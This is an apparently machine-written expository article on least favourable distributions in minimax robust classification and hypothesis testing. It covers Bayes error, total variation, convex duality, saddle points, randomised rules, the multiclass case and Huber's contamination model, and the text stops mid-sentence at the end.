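# Least favourable distributions in worst-case minimax classification: the convex reformulation and the meaning of the worst-case risk

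## The classification problem when the class distributions are uncertain

A classifier is a rule that uses measurements to sort items into classes. In minimax classification, the designer does not know exactly how the measurements are distributed in each class, and instead specifies a set of probability distributions that each class might follow. The aim is a rule that makes as few errors as possible when the true distributions are the worst ones in those sets. Statisticians call this robust hypothesis testing, and engineers call it robust detection. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) traces the subject to a 1965 paper by Peter Huber. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the worst distributions. These are usually called least favourable distributions, and they are the members of the sets, one for each class, that are hardest to tell apart.

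### Two errors and how to combine them

Suppose a blood test returns a low, medium or high reading, and everyone who takes it is either healthy (class 1) or ill (class 2). The reading is the *feature*, written $x$. In larger problems, $x$ is a long list of numbers, such as the pixels of a scan. Readings from healthy people follow the distribution $P_1$, and readings from ill people follow $P_2$. These are the *class-conditional distributions*.

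A deterministic classifier attaches one fixed label to each value of $x$. A randomised classifier attaches a probability: it labels $x$ as class 1 with probability $\pi(x)$ and as class 2 with probability $1-\pi(x)$. Deterministic rules are the special case in which $\pi(x)$ is always 0 or 1. *Supervised classification via minimax probabilistic transformations* (2019) sets up classification in this way, and Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, define a hypothesis test by the same kind of function. So a theorem about choosing between two hypotheses from one observation is also a theorem about classifying one item. (Tossing a coin over a diagnosis may seem an odd thing to want. According to Fauß and colleagues, the effect on performance is often negligible, though it can be crucial for robust rules with small samples, and the mathematics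 is easier with randomised rules included.)

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, with probabilities

$$e_1(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[1-\pi(x)],\qquad e_2(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[\pi(x)].$$

Here $e_1$ is the probability that the rule mislabels a healthy person and $e_2$ the probability that it mislabels an ill one. In testing they are the type I and type II errors. Authors combine them differently, which makes it easy to misread one paper's numbers by another's convention:

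- *Total error* is the sum, $R(\pi;P_1,P_2)=e_1+e_2$. From here on, "error" without a qualifier means this.
- *Average error* is $(e_1+e_2)/2$, the fraction of items that the rule mislabels when the two classes are equally common.
- *Maximum error* is the larger of $e_1$ and $e_2$.

The average error is half the total error, but the total only bounds the maximum error, which lies between half the total and the whole of it. A total error of 0.2 could be 0.1 on each class, or zero on healthy people and 0.2 on ill people. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) raises the same objection to a standard family of lower bounds in statistics, which depend on the two errors only through their sum and so cannot separate their roles.

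The natural reference point for total error is 1. A rule that calls everybody healthy has $e_1=0$ and $e_2=1$, so its total error is 1 whatever the distributions are. Hait (2026) notes this for the equivalent constant test in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*. A fair coin also has a total error of 1. Any rule with a total error above 1 can be improved by swapping its labels.

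If the classes are not equally common, a weighted average is more suitable. For example, if one person in ten is ill, the overall error rate is $0.9\,e_1+0.1\,e_2$. Sometimes the class frequencies are unknown too. Schniter (2002), in *Hypothesis Testing*, handles that case by taking the worst frequencies for each rule, which turns the weighted average into the maximum error. The frequencies that make the problem hardest are called the "least favourable prior". This prior describes how common each class is, unlike least favourable distributions, which describe the features within each class.

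### The best classifier for known distributions

Suppose for now that the designer knows $P_1$ and $P_2$, and write $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ for the probabilities that they give to the point $x$. (For continuous features these are densities, and integrals replace the sums below.) Total error is then a sum over points:

$$R(\pi;P_1,P_2)=\sum_x\big[(1-\pi(x))\,p_1(x)+\pi(x)\,p_2(x)\big].$$

The bracket is a weighted average of $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$, and the designer may pick the weights separately at every point. The average is smallest when all the weight is on the smaller density, so $\pi(x)=1$ if $p_1(x)>p_2(x)$. The best rule is therefore to choose the class with the higher density, and at a tie any choice is equally good.

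What remains is $\sum_x\min\{p_1(x),p_2(x)\}$, the *shared mass* of the two distributions. On a graph it is the area that lies under both curves.

The shared mass has a second form. For any two numbers, $\min\{a,b\}=\tfrac12(a+b-|a-b|)$. Summing this over all points, and using the fact that each distribution sums to 1, gives a shared mass of $1-\tfrac12\sum_x|p_1(x)-p_2(x)|$. The subtracted term is the *total variation distance* $\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. To see why, note that the event with the largest difference consists of all points where $p_1$ exceeds $p_2$. The excess there must equal the shortfall everywhere else, so each accounts for half of the sum of absolute differences. Therefore

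$$\min_\pi R(\pi;P_1,P_2)=\sum_x\min\{p_1(x),p_2(x)\}=1-\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2).$$

This is the *Bayes error* for the pair, measured as total error. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives a full proof for deterministic rules under the name of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and Xie and colleagues give the version for randomised rules. The formula also appears as $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, for instance in *Mimic and Classify* (2018), which uses average error.

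For the blood test, suppose the numbers are these:

| Reading | Healthy, $p_1$ | Ill, $p_2$ | Smaller of the two | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | healthy |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | either |
| High | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | ill |

The shared mass is 0.5. The total variation distance is also 0.5, which is the difference between the two classes' probabilities of a low reading, 0.6 and 0.1. No classifier can get the sum of the two classes' error rates below 0.5, so if the classes are equally common, at least one person in four receives the wrong label.

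How the rule breaks the tie at "medium" doesn't change the total error, but it does change how the errors are divided between healthy and ill people. If the rule calls every medium reading healthy, it mislabels 0.1 of healthy people and 0.4 of ill people. If it tosses a coin at "medium", it mislabels 0.25 of each group. The coin toss lowers the maximum error from 0.4 to 0.25, and no deterministic rule gets it below 0.4.

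The coin toss in that example does not raise the total error, but in other cases it does. *Figure 7.4* (Vandenberghe and Grant, 2005), a script that accompanies a textbook on convex optimisation, uses the distributions (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10) on four points. The shared mass is 0.30, and the rule whose total error equals it errs with probability 0.10 on class 1 and 0.20 on class 2. To make the larger error as small as possible, the rule must label the second point as class 2 one time in three. Both errors are then 1/6, and the total rises to 1/3. Minimising the total error and minimising the larger error therefore have different solutions, although both solutions have the same form. Fauß and colleagues list three common criteria: a weighted sum of the errors, an average weighted by class frequency, and the error on one class under a cap on the other. The best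 rule for each compares the *likelihood ratio* $p_2(x)/p_1(x)$ with a threshold. Only the threshold changes, and for total error it is 1.

### Why nobody knows the distributions

So far we have assumed that $P_1$ and $P_2$ are known. In practice the designer has training examples instead, and the obvious substitute for each class-conditional distribution is the *empirical distribution*, which puts equal weight on each training example of the class.

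This goes badly wrong when there are few examples. Xie and colleagues use five samples from each of two normal distributions as an illustration. Continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so the two empirical distributions have no point in common, their shared mass is zero, and the formula gives an error of zero. But the true distributions overlap, so every classifier makes some errors. For example, two normal distributions with unit variance and means 2 apart share a mass of about 0.32, by a formula that Hait uses (twice the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds half the gap between the means). The empirical distributions also have what Xie and colleagues call "holes", places where data can easily occur but none has occurred yet. At a new point inside a hole, both empirical probabilities are zero, so the rule "choose the class with the higher density" gives no answer.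 Medical datasets often have few examples because patients with a given disease are scarce.

More data would fix that problem, but other sources of mismatch persist however large the sample. Some of the data may be corrupt. Fauß and colleagues mention mislabelled database entries, defective sensors, bursts of radio noise, and recordings disturbed by a patient's movement. The distributions may also change after deployment, as when a hospital buys a new blood analyser and the readings drift. An adversary may also manipulate the data, as when a spammer rewords messages until they pass the filter. Planning for the worst case is cautious and may well be too pessimistic for noise or drift, but it closely matches what an adversary who has studied the classifier will do.

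When the designer can reliably estimate the unknown quantities from the available data, Fauß and colleagues usually prefer methods that adapt to those estimates. They recommend minimax design where no efficient estimator exists, where conditions change too fast for estimation, or where whole distributions are uncertain.

### The minimax problem

An *uncertainty set* is the set of distributions that a class may follow in the worst-case analysis. We write $\mathcal{P}_1$ and $\mathcal{P}_2$ for the uncertainty sets of the two classes. Many such sets are centred on a *nominal distribution*, which the designer assumes or estimates from data, and have a *radius*, which limits how far the true distribution may lie from the centre. The definition of "far" is a modelling decision, and contamination, transport distances, known averages and bounded perturbations all lead to different sets.

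The minimax problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1,\;P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2}\;R(\pi;P_1,P_2).$$

The *inner maximisation* finds the highest risk a given classifier can have over the possible distributions, which is its *worst-case risk*. The *outer minimisation* finds the smallest worst-case risk over all classifiers, which is the *minimax risk*. (Strictly, these should be a supremum and an infimum, since a maximum or minimum need not exist.) Under certain conditions the minimum and maximum can be swapped without changing the value, which makes least favourable distributions very useful.

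Each class in the blood test can now differ from its column in the table by a total variation distance of at most 0.1, so up to 0.1 of the probability can move from some readings to others. For the rule that tosses a coin at "medium", the inner maximisation splits into one problem per class because the two sets are separate. For healthy people, this rule never errs at "low" and always errs at "high", so the worst change moves 0.1 from "low" to "high". The distribution becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with an error of $0.15+0.2=0.35$. The mirror-image change gives the same error for ill people. The worst-case risk of this rule is therefore 0.70, compared with 0.50 at the nominal distributions.

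At a radius of 0.25, the two sets touch, because the distribution (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) lies within 0.25 of both columns. If both classes follow that distribution, every classifier has a total error of 1, so the minimax risk is 1 and the constant rule is as good as any other. Fauß and colleagues note that sets that are too small give no protection, while sets that are too large produce a rule that works poorly under ordinary conditions.

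Some methods use a single uncertainty set for features and labels together, so the class frequencies can also vary within the set. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this and minimises the worst-case probability of error. The same approach works with other losses, as in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026). In each case, if the true distribution belongs to the uncertainty set, the minimax risk is an upper bound on the minimax rule's true expected loss.

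### The vocabulary of convex optimisation

The inner maximisation is easy to do by hand with three readings, but when the features are continuous it becomes a search over a set of distributions that can't be described by a finite list of numbers. Most progress on the problem consists of rewriting that search as a convex program.

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A function is *convex* if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two points on the graph, and *concave* if its negative is convex. A *convex program* minimises a convex function, or maximises a concave one, over a convex set. As Boyd and Vandenberghe explain in *Convex Optimization*, such programs are useful mainly because any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall, and reliable algorithms find it.

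Their lighting example shows how similar an easy problem and a hard one can look. The task is to set the power of many lamps so that a surface receives the desired light. The problem stays easy under a rule that no ten lamps may use more than half of the total power, but becomes extremely difficult under a rule that at most half of the lamps may be on. The second rule breaks convexity because the average of two permitted settings may have every lamp on.

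The set of deterministic classifiers is not convex either. Averaging the rule that classifies medium readings as healthy with the rule that classifies them as ill gives the coin toss, which is not deterministic. The set of randomised classifiers is convex, and so is the set of all distributions on a given list of points, because a mixture of two distributions is again a distribution. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the convexity of distributions for a related criterion. Its method divides the feature space into cells, represents each density as a list of nonnegative numbers with a fixed total, and computes least favourable distributions by convex optimisation.

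A *linear program* is the simplest convex program, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Finding the best $\pi$ for two known distributions on finitely many points is one. A smaller example comes from teaching notes by Friedman. A café makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ units of two drinks and wants to

$$\text{maximise } 4x_1+5x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+2x_2\le 8,\;\; x_1+x_2\le 5,\;\; 2x_1+x_2\le 8,\;\; x_1,x_2\ge 0.$$

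The choice $x_1=2$, $x_2=3$ satisfies every constraint and yields 23. Adding the first constraint to three times the second gives $4x_1+5x_2\le 8+15=23$, so 23 is the maximum.

The *dual problem* is the search for the best proof of this kind. Give the three constraints nonnegative weights $y_1,y_2,y_3$, and require the weighted sum to cover the objective:

$$\text{minimise } 8y_1+5y_2+8y_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_1+y_2+2y_3\ge 4,\;\; 2y_1+y_2+y_3\ge 5,\;\; y_1,y_2,y_3\ge 0.$$

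The solution is $(1,3,0)$, again with value 23. Each weight is also the rate at which the objective changes when its constraint's limit is raised slightly. The second constraint is the supply of coffee, and its weight of 3 means that a little more coffee would raise the objective by 3 per unit. The third constraint has slack at the optimum, so its weight is zero.

Every permitted choice of weights gives an upper bound on the original maximum. This is *weak duality*, and it holds with or without convexity. *Strong duality* means that the best such bound equals the maximum, as it does here. It always holds for a linear program with a finite optimum, and usually for other convex programs. For these, Boyd and Vandenberghe give a simple sufficient condition: some point satisfies all the inequality constraints strictly. When the original problem is a maximisation over distributions, weak duality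 means that any permitted point of the dual gives a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case error, even if the solver stops before it reaches the optimum.

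## How least favourable distributions solve the worst-case problem

Solving the minimax problem directly requires finding the worst distributions for every candidate classifier. When the uncertainty sets are convex, the designer can instead find the least favourable distributions, the pair that is hardest to tell apart, without considering any particular classifier, and then build the classifier for that pair.

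In a small example that shows most of the mechanism, the feature has two possible values, $a$ and $b$. Class 1 puts probability at least 0.7 on $a$, and class 2 puts probability at least 0.6 on $b$. A classifier consists of two numbers, $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$, the probabilities of choosing class 1 at $a$ and at $b$.

### The worst response to a fixed classifier

For a fixed rule $\pi$, the inner maximisation splits into one problem per class, as it did in the blood test, because each class's error depends only on its own distribution:

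$$\max_{P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1,\,P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2}R(\pi;P_1,P_2)=\max_{P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1}\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[1-\pi(x)]+\max_{P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2}\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[\pi(x)].$$

Both problems on the right are linear in the distribution. For class 1, each point $x$ has a fixed penalty $1-\pi(x)$, and the worst $P_1$ puts as much probability on high-penalty points as its set allows. The pair that solves the two problems is the *worst response* to $\pi$.

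The obvious rule in the example labels $a$ as class 1 and $b$ as class 2. It errs on class 1 only at $b$, where $P_1$ can put probability at most 0.3, and on class 2 only at $a$, where $P_2$ can put at most 0.4. The worst-case distributions are therefore $P_1=(0.7,0.3)$ and $P_2=(0.4,0.6)$, and the worst-case risk is $0.3+0.4=0.7$. For the reversed rule, which labels $a$ as class 2 and $b$ as class 1, the worst-case distributions are instead $P_1=(1,0)$ and $P_2=(0,1)$, which make the rule wrong every time and give a total error of 2.

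For a given classifier, the search for the worst-case distributions splits into one problem per class only if each class has its own uncertainty set. Fauß and colleagues mention a non-standard variant with one joint set of pairs, in which the distributions allowed for one class depend on the true distribution of the other. The search is then a single problem over pairs.

### Two meanings of "least favourable"

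The worst response to the reversed rule is the easiest pair in the whole problem. Its two distributions do not overlap, so its Bayes error is zero, and the total error of 2 comes entirely from the bad rule. A *least favourable pair* is a different object: it is the pair with the largest Bayes error, so it solves

$$\max_{P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1,\,P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2}\;\min_\pi R(\pi;P_1,P_2),$$

and no particular classifier enters its definition.

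Many authors use one name for both. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Weighted k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the solution of the inner maximisation "least favorable distributions". *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018), which concerns tests that collect observations one at a time, refers to least favourable distributions "for a given testing policy", and these also depend on the observations so far. The shared name causes little trouble once the minimax rule has been found, for reasons given below, but for any other rule the two can differ greatly.

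To find the least favourable pair in the two-point example, let $c\le 0.3$ be the probability of $b$ under $P_1$, and $d\le 0.4$ the probability of $a$ under $P_2$. The smaller probability is $d$ at $a$ and $c$ at $b$, so the shared mass is $c+d$. Its maximum is $0.7$, reached at $c=0.3$ and $d=0.4$. The least favourable pair is therefore $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, which is also the pair found earlier as the worst response to the obvious rule.

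### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

The minimax problem and the search for a least favourable pair differ only in the order of the two operations. It helps to picture a game in which one player picks the rule and an opponent picks the distributions. Whoever moves second sees the other's choice and can do no worse for it. For any rule $\pi'$ and any pair $(P_1,P_2)$,

$$\min_\pi R(\pi;P_1,P_2)\;\le\;R(\pi';P_1,P_2)\;\le\;\max_{P_1',P_2'}R(\pi';P_1',P_2'),$$

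so the Bayes error of any pair is at most the worst-case risk of any rule. This is weak duality again, and it gives a cheap test of optimality. In the blood test with a total variation radius of 0.1, the rule that tosses a coin at "medium" has a worst-case risk of 0.70. The pair $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ belongs to the two sets and has a shared mass of $0.2+0.3+0.2=0.70$. No rule can go below 0.70 and no pair can go above it, so the coin toss is a minimax rule and the pair is least favourable.

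The two orders also agree in the two-point example. If $\pi(a)\ge\pi(b)$, the worst response is the pair $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$, and the worst-case risk is $1-0.3\,(\pi(a)-\pi(b))$. If $\pi(a)<\pi(b)$, the worst-case risk is $1-\pi(a)+\pi(b)$, which exceeds 1. The smallest worst-case risk is therefore 0.7, at $\pi(a)=1$ and $\pi(b)=0$, which equals the largest Bayes error.

The agreement holds whenever there are finitely many feature values and both uncertainty sets are convex and *compact*, which here means bounded and closed under limits. The minimax risk then equals $V$, the largest Bayes error of any pair of distributions, one from each set.

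Suppose instead that the minimax risk is larger, and choose a number $w$ between the two. Then every rule has a total error above $w$ against some pair. The set of randomised rules is compact, so finitely many pairs, say $k$ of them, are enough: every rule has an error above $w$ against at least one of the $k$. Now record the $k$ errors of each rule as a point in $k$-dimensional space. Total error is linear in the rule, and a mixture of two rules is a rule, so these points form a convex set. That set contains no point whose coordinates are all at most $w$. A separating hyperplane therefore exists, which means that there are nonnegative weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ with sum 1 such that

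$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,R(\pi;P_1^i,P_2^i)>w\quad\text{for every rule }\pi.$$

But total error is also linear in the distributions, so the left side is the error of $\pi$ against the mixed pair $\big(\sum_i\alpha_iP_1^i,\;\sum_i\alpha_iP_2^i\big)$. This pair belongs to the uncertainty sets because they are convex. Every rule has error greater than $w$ against this pair, so the pair's Bayes error is above $V$, which contradicts the choice of $V$.

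The argument relies mainly on convexity on both sides of the minimax problem. Compactness of the uncertainty sets only ensures that some pair of distributions attains the largest Bayes error.

Now take a minimax rule $\pi^*$ and a least favourable pair $(P_1^*,P_2^*)$. The error $R(\pi^*;P_1^*,P_2^*)$ is at least the Bayes error of the pair and at most the worst-case risk of the rule. Both of these equal $V$, so for every rule $\pi$ and every permitted pair $(P_1,P_2)$,

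$$R(\pi^*;P_1,P_2)\;\le\;R(\pi^*;P_1^*,P_2^*)\;\le\;R(\pi;P_1^*,P_2^*).$$

This is the *saddle point*: neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The left inequality means that the least favourable pair is a worst response to the minimax rule, which is why the double usage is often harmless. The right inequality means that the minimax rule is a best classifier for the least favourable pair. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with a Relative Entropy Tolerance* (2007) uses these two conditions to guess a solution. The test must be Bayes-optimal for the pair, and each density must maximise its own class's error under that test. Lagrange multipliers turn the second condition into an explicit form. Any candidate that meets both conditions solves the problem, since a saddle point by itself proves that the two orders have the same value.

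### A search for the closest pair

After the exchange, the minimum over rules is the shared mass, and what remains is

$$\max_{P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1,\,P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2}\sum_x\min\{p_1(x),p_2(x)\}\;=\;1-\min_{P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1,\,P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2}\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2).$$

As Xie and colleagues point out, the least favourable distributions are the two distributions, one from each set, that are closest in total variation. The problem of finding them no longer involves the classifier.

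The objective is also concave, because the minimum of two linear functions is concave and so is a sum of concave functions. The search is therefore a convex program and, as Fauß and colleagues note, any locally least favourable pair is also globally least favourable.

With finitely many points, the problem is easy to write for a solver. Add a variable $m(x)$ for the shared mass at each point, and

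$$\text{maximise }\sum_x m(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(x)\le p_1(x),\;\; m(x)\le p_2(x),\;\; P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1,\;P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2.$$

If linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets, this is a linear program. Its dual is worth working out. Give the constraint $m(x)\le p_1(x)$ a weight $\lambda_1(x)\ge0$ and the constraint $m(x)\le p_2(x)$ a weight $\lambda_2(x)\ge0$. Since $m(x)$ may be any number, the bound is finite only if $\lambda_1(x)+\lambda_2(x)=1$ at every point. Write $\pi(x)$ for $\lambda_2(x)$, and the bound becomes

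$$\max_{P_1\in\mathcal{P}_1,\,P_2\in\mathcal{P}_2}\sum_x\big[(1-\pi(x))\,p_1(x)+\pi(x)\,p_2(x)\big],$$

which is exactly the worst-case risk of the rule $\pi$. The dual of the search for a least favourable pair is therefore the original minimax problem, the dual weights are a minimax classifier, and the exchange of minimum and maximum is strong duality. In the two-point example, the binding constraint at $a$ is $m(a)\le p_2(a)$, so its weight $\pi(a)$ is 1. At $b$ the other constraint binds, and $\pi(b)$ is 0.

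Machine learning researchers reached the same exchange by a different route. In *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, Farnia and Tse (2016) trace it to the principle of maximum entropy, Edwin Jaynes's proposal to act on the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts. Flemming Topsøe showed that this is the best play in a game against an opponent who picks the distribution, when the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended the result to many other losses, and Farnia and Tse extended it to prediction from features. They call the smallest expected loss that any rule can reach the "conditional entropy" for that loss. When the loss counts errors, the conditional entropy is the Bayes error.

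Finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes on a training set is NP-hard, but the minimax problem for the same count of errors becomes a concave maximisation over a convex set. That problem can still be very large. For example, a genome with three million variable sites, each with three possible values, has $3^{3{,}000{,}000}$ possible feature vectors, and no computer can hold a variable for each. Much of the work on particular uncertainty sets goes into eliminating most of these variables.

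### Ties and the need for randomised rules

The minimax rule is a best classifier for the least favourable pair, but a best classifier for that pair need not be minimax. If $p_1^*(x)\ne p_2^*(x)$ at every point, the best classifier is unique and must be the minimax rule. Where $p_1^*(x)=p_2^*(x)$, either label is equally good against the least favourable pair, but some choices may be bad against other pairs.

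A variant of the blood test shows this. Suppose that readings follow $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ for healthy people and $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$ for ill people, except that an ageing analyser sometimes reports an extreme reading as medium. Among healthy people, it moves a probability $s$ from "low" and the same amount from "high" to "medium". Among ill people, who go through a different machine, the amount is $t$. Both $s$ and $t$ lie between 0 and 0.1. The shared mass is

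$$(0.2-t)+(0.3+2\min\{s,t\})+(0.2-s)=0.7-|s-t|,$$

so every pair with $s=t$ is least favourable, and "medium" is a tie in all of them.

Any best classifier for such a pair labels low readings as healthy and high readings as ill. Let $q$ be the probability that it labels a medium reading as healthy. Its total error against a general pair is

$$0.7+(1-2q)(s-t).$$

The total error is 0.7 for the least favourable pairs, whatever $q$ is. But it rises to 0.8 at $s=0$, $t=0.1$ if the rule always calls medium readings healthy ($q=1$), and at $s=0.1$, $t=0$ if it always calls them ill ($q=0$). Only deciding medium readings by a coin toss ($q=\tfrac12$) keeps the total error at 0.7 for every pair.

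Every deterministic rule has a worst-case risk of at least 0.8 in this problem, although the largest Bayes error is 0.7. The exchange therefore fails if only deterministic rules are allowed, and the proof no longer holds at the step that mixes two rules. Farnia and Tse allow randomised rules to make the set of rules convex. The dual weights form a minimax rule, so they resolve ties automatically, and here they must give "medium" a weight of $\tfrac12$.

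The coin toss also shows that a worst response to the minimax rule need not be least favourable. Its total error is 0.7 against every pair, so every pair is a worst response, including $s=0.1$, $t=0$, whose Bayes error is only 0.6. (If both groups used the same machine, $s$ would always equal $t$. The sets would no longer vary separately, and any way of breaking the tie would do.)

The search for the closest pair of densities often produces ties, because moving probability to a point raises the shared mass only until the two densities are equal there. Fauß and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions, of variance 4 and means $-2$ and 2, in which each true density may lie anywhere between 0.7 and 3 times its nominal value. The least favourable densities are equal over an interval around zero. Under the least favourable distribution, the probability of a false alarm is about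 12.5% if the rule decides against an alarm throughout that interval, and about 50.7% if it decides for one. By symmetry, the other error probability moves the opposite way, so their sum stays near 0.63. Fauß and colleagues treat a strong dependence on the tie rule as a warning that the uncertainty sets may be too large.

Sometimes a minimax rule exists only among randomised rules. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, this can happen when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, defines the sets of distributions. Randomisation solves the problem for one observation at a time, but it does not carry over to tests that multiply likelihood ratios from several observations.

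### Continuous features and Sion's theorem

With continuous features, the proof for finitely many points no longer applies as it stands. The usual replacement is Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem. In the form needed here, it allows the minimum and maximum to be exchanged when both sets are convex, at least one is compact, and the objective is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, with a mild form of continuity in each. For the maximiser, this is upper semicontinuity, which means that when a sequence of distributions converges, the error at the limit must not fall below the limit of the errors.

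The theorem does not apply directly to one important case, the Wasserstein ball, which is the set of distributions within a given average travel distance of the nominal one. According to Xie and colleagues, this is because the set of all randomised tests does not come with a suitable topology, and because the ball need not be compact when the feature space is not.

The objection about compactness is the weaker of the two. *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (2020) proves that a Wasserstein ball of order $p$ is compact under convergence in distribution whenever its centre has a finite $p$-th moment and closed bounded sets in the feature space are compact. The first condition always holds when the centre is an empirical distribution, and the second holds for ordinary numerical features.

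Upper semicontinuity is more of a problem, because a classifier can jump from one label to the other. Suppose that the nominal distribution of class 1 has all its mass at 0, that the radius is 0.5, and that the rule chooses class 1 for $x\le1$ and class 2 for $x>1$. The radius limits the average distance moved to 0.5, so slightly less than half of the mass can move to a point just beyond 1. The error can therefore come as close to 0.5 as we like. In the limit, however, half of the mass sits exactly at 1, where the rule is correct, and the error drops to zero. This rule therefore has no worst response. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes another way a worst case can fail to exist, in which a vanishing share of the mass moves ever farther while the Wasserstein distance from the nominal distribution stays constant. This matters for unbounded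 losses, but not for a count of errors, which is at most 1 per item.

Sion's theorem applies to smoother losses. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) verifies that its uncertainty set is compact and its expected loss is upper semicontinuous, then uses the theorem to exchange the minimisation and maximisation.

The remaining obstacle is to find a topology in which the randomised rules are compact. Functional analysis provides one if every distribution in the sets has a density with respect to one common measure, and the exchange then follows. But a Wasserstein ball on a continuous space also contains distributions that put some of their mass on any given point, so no single measure gives them all densities. Xie and colleagues therefore prove the exchange directly, by solving the problem on the training points and extending the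 rule to the rest of the space.

### More than two classes

With $M$ classes, a randomised classifier gives each point a list of probabilities $\pi_1(x),\dots,\pi_M(x)$ with sum 1, and the total error is $\sum_m\mathbb{E}_{P_m}[1-\pi_m(x)]$. At a single point, the contribution is

$$\sum_{m}(1-\pi_m(x))\,p_m(x)=\sum_m p_m(x)-\sum_m\pi_m(x)\,p_m(x).$$

As with two classes, the best rule puts all the weight on the most probable class. Adding over the points gives the formula that Zhu and colleagues prove:

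$$\min_\pi R(\pi;P_1,\dots,P_M)=M-\sum_x\max_{1\le m\le M}p_m(x).$$

For two classes, the smallest total error is again the shared mass. When all $M$ distributions are identical, it equals $M-1$, the total error of guessing. With three classes on three points, each class might have probability 0.6 on its own point and 0.2 on each of the others. The largest probabilities at the three points then add up to 1.8, so the smallest total error is $3-1.8=1.2$, or 0.4 per item if the classes are equally common.

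With $M$ classes, least favourable distributions minimise the convex function $\sum_x\max_m p_m(x)$, and the proof of the exchange for two distributions also works for $M$. Zhu and colleagues derive the exchange from convex duality for Wasserstein sets restricted to the training points. They describe the objective as a total margin, which sums, over all points and classes, the gap between a point's largest probability under any class and its probability under the given class. For two classes, that margin is twice the total variation distance.

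With more classes, it is harder to find distributions that remain least favourable when the weights on the errors change. A class that lies between two others can move towards one neighbour only by moving probability that could have gone towards the other. Fauß and colleagues illustrate this with three normal distributions of variance 4, spaced 3 apart, in which up to a quarter of the data may be outliers. They minimise a weighted sum of two divergences, and as the weights change, the minimising distributions shift their mass from one class towards another. In general, no choice of distributions makes every pair of classes as confusable as possible at once, so a designer who changes the weights on the errors may have to solve the problem again. Splitting the task into robust tests between pairs of classes does not restore the guarantee, because some of those tests will run on items from a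 third class they were not designed for.

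## Contaminated data: Huber's solution and when one pair serves every test

With two classes, the designer can sometimes avoid this repeated work, because for some uncertainty sets one pair of distributions is least favourable for every weighting of the errors and any number of observations per item. Huber (1965) found the first such pair in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*. In Huber's model, the designer knows the distribution of each class, except for a small fraction of bad data that may follow any distribution.

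### The least favourable densities

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the nominal distributions of the two classes, $f_1$ and $f_2$ their densities, and $L(x)=f_2(x)/f_1(x)$ the nominal likelihood ratio. The contamination set for class $k$ is

$$\mathcal{P}_k=\{(1-\varepsilon)F_k+\varepsilon H:\ H\text{ is any distribution}\}.$$

A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the class follows the nominal distribution, and the rest are outliers. As Fauß and colleagues point out, this model is pessimistic about the outliers, since it allows absurd readings that a simple check would catch. It is also optimistic about the clean data, since it assumes they follow the nominal distribution exactly.

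The closest pair can be built from the scaled densities $(1-\varepsilon)f_1$ and $(1-\varepsilon)f_2$, which leave each class a probability $\varepsilon$ to place. Adding probability to a class raises the shared mass wherever that class has the smaller density. As long as neither density overtakes the other, all of the added probability adds to the shared mass, whose largest possible value is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)S+2\varepsilon$, where $S$ is the nominal shared mass.

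Many placements reach this value. Only one kind remains least favourable when the weights on the errors change. If class 1 errors cost $t$ times as much as class 2 errors, the smallest weighted error is $\sum_x\min\{t\,p_1(x),p_2(x)\}$, and class 1 outliers raise it only at points where $p_2/p_1$ exceeds $t$. To be right for every $t$, the outliers must go to the points with the highest ratio and bring it down to a common level $c''$. Class 2 outliers do the same at the other end, and raise the lowest ratios to a common level $c'$. The resulting densities are

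$$p_1^*(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\max\Big\{f_1(x),\tfrac{1}{c''}f_2(x)\Big\},\qquad p_2^*(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\max\{f_2(x),\,c'f_1(x)\}.$$

Each density must have total probability 1, and this fixes the two levels. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, write the conditions as

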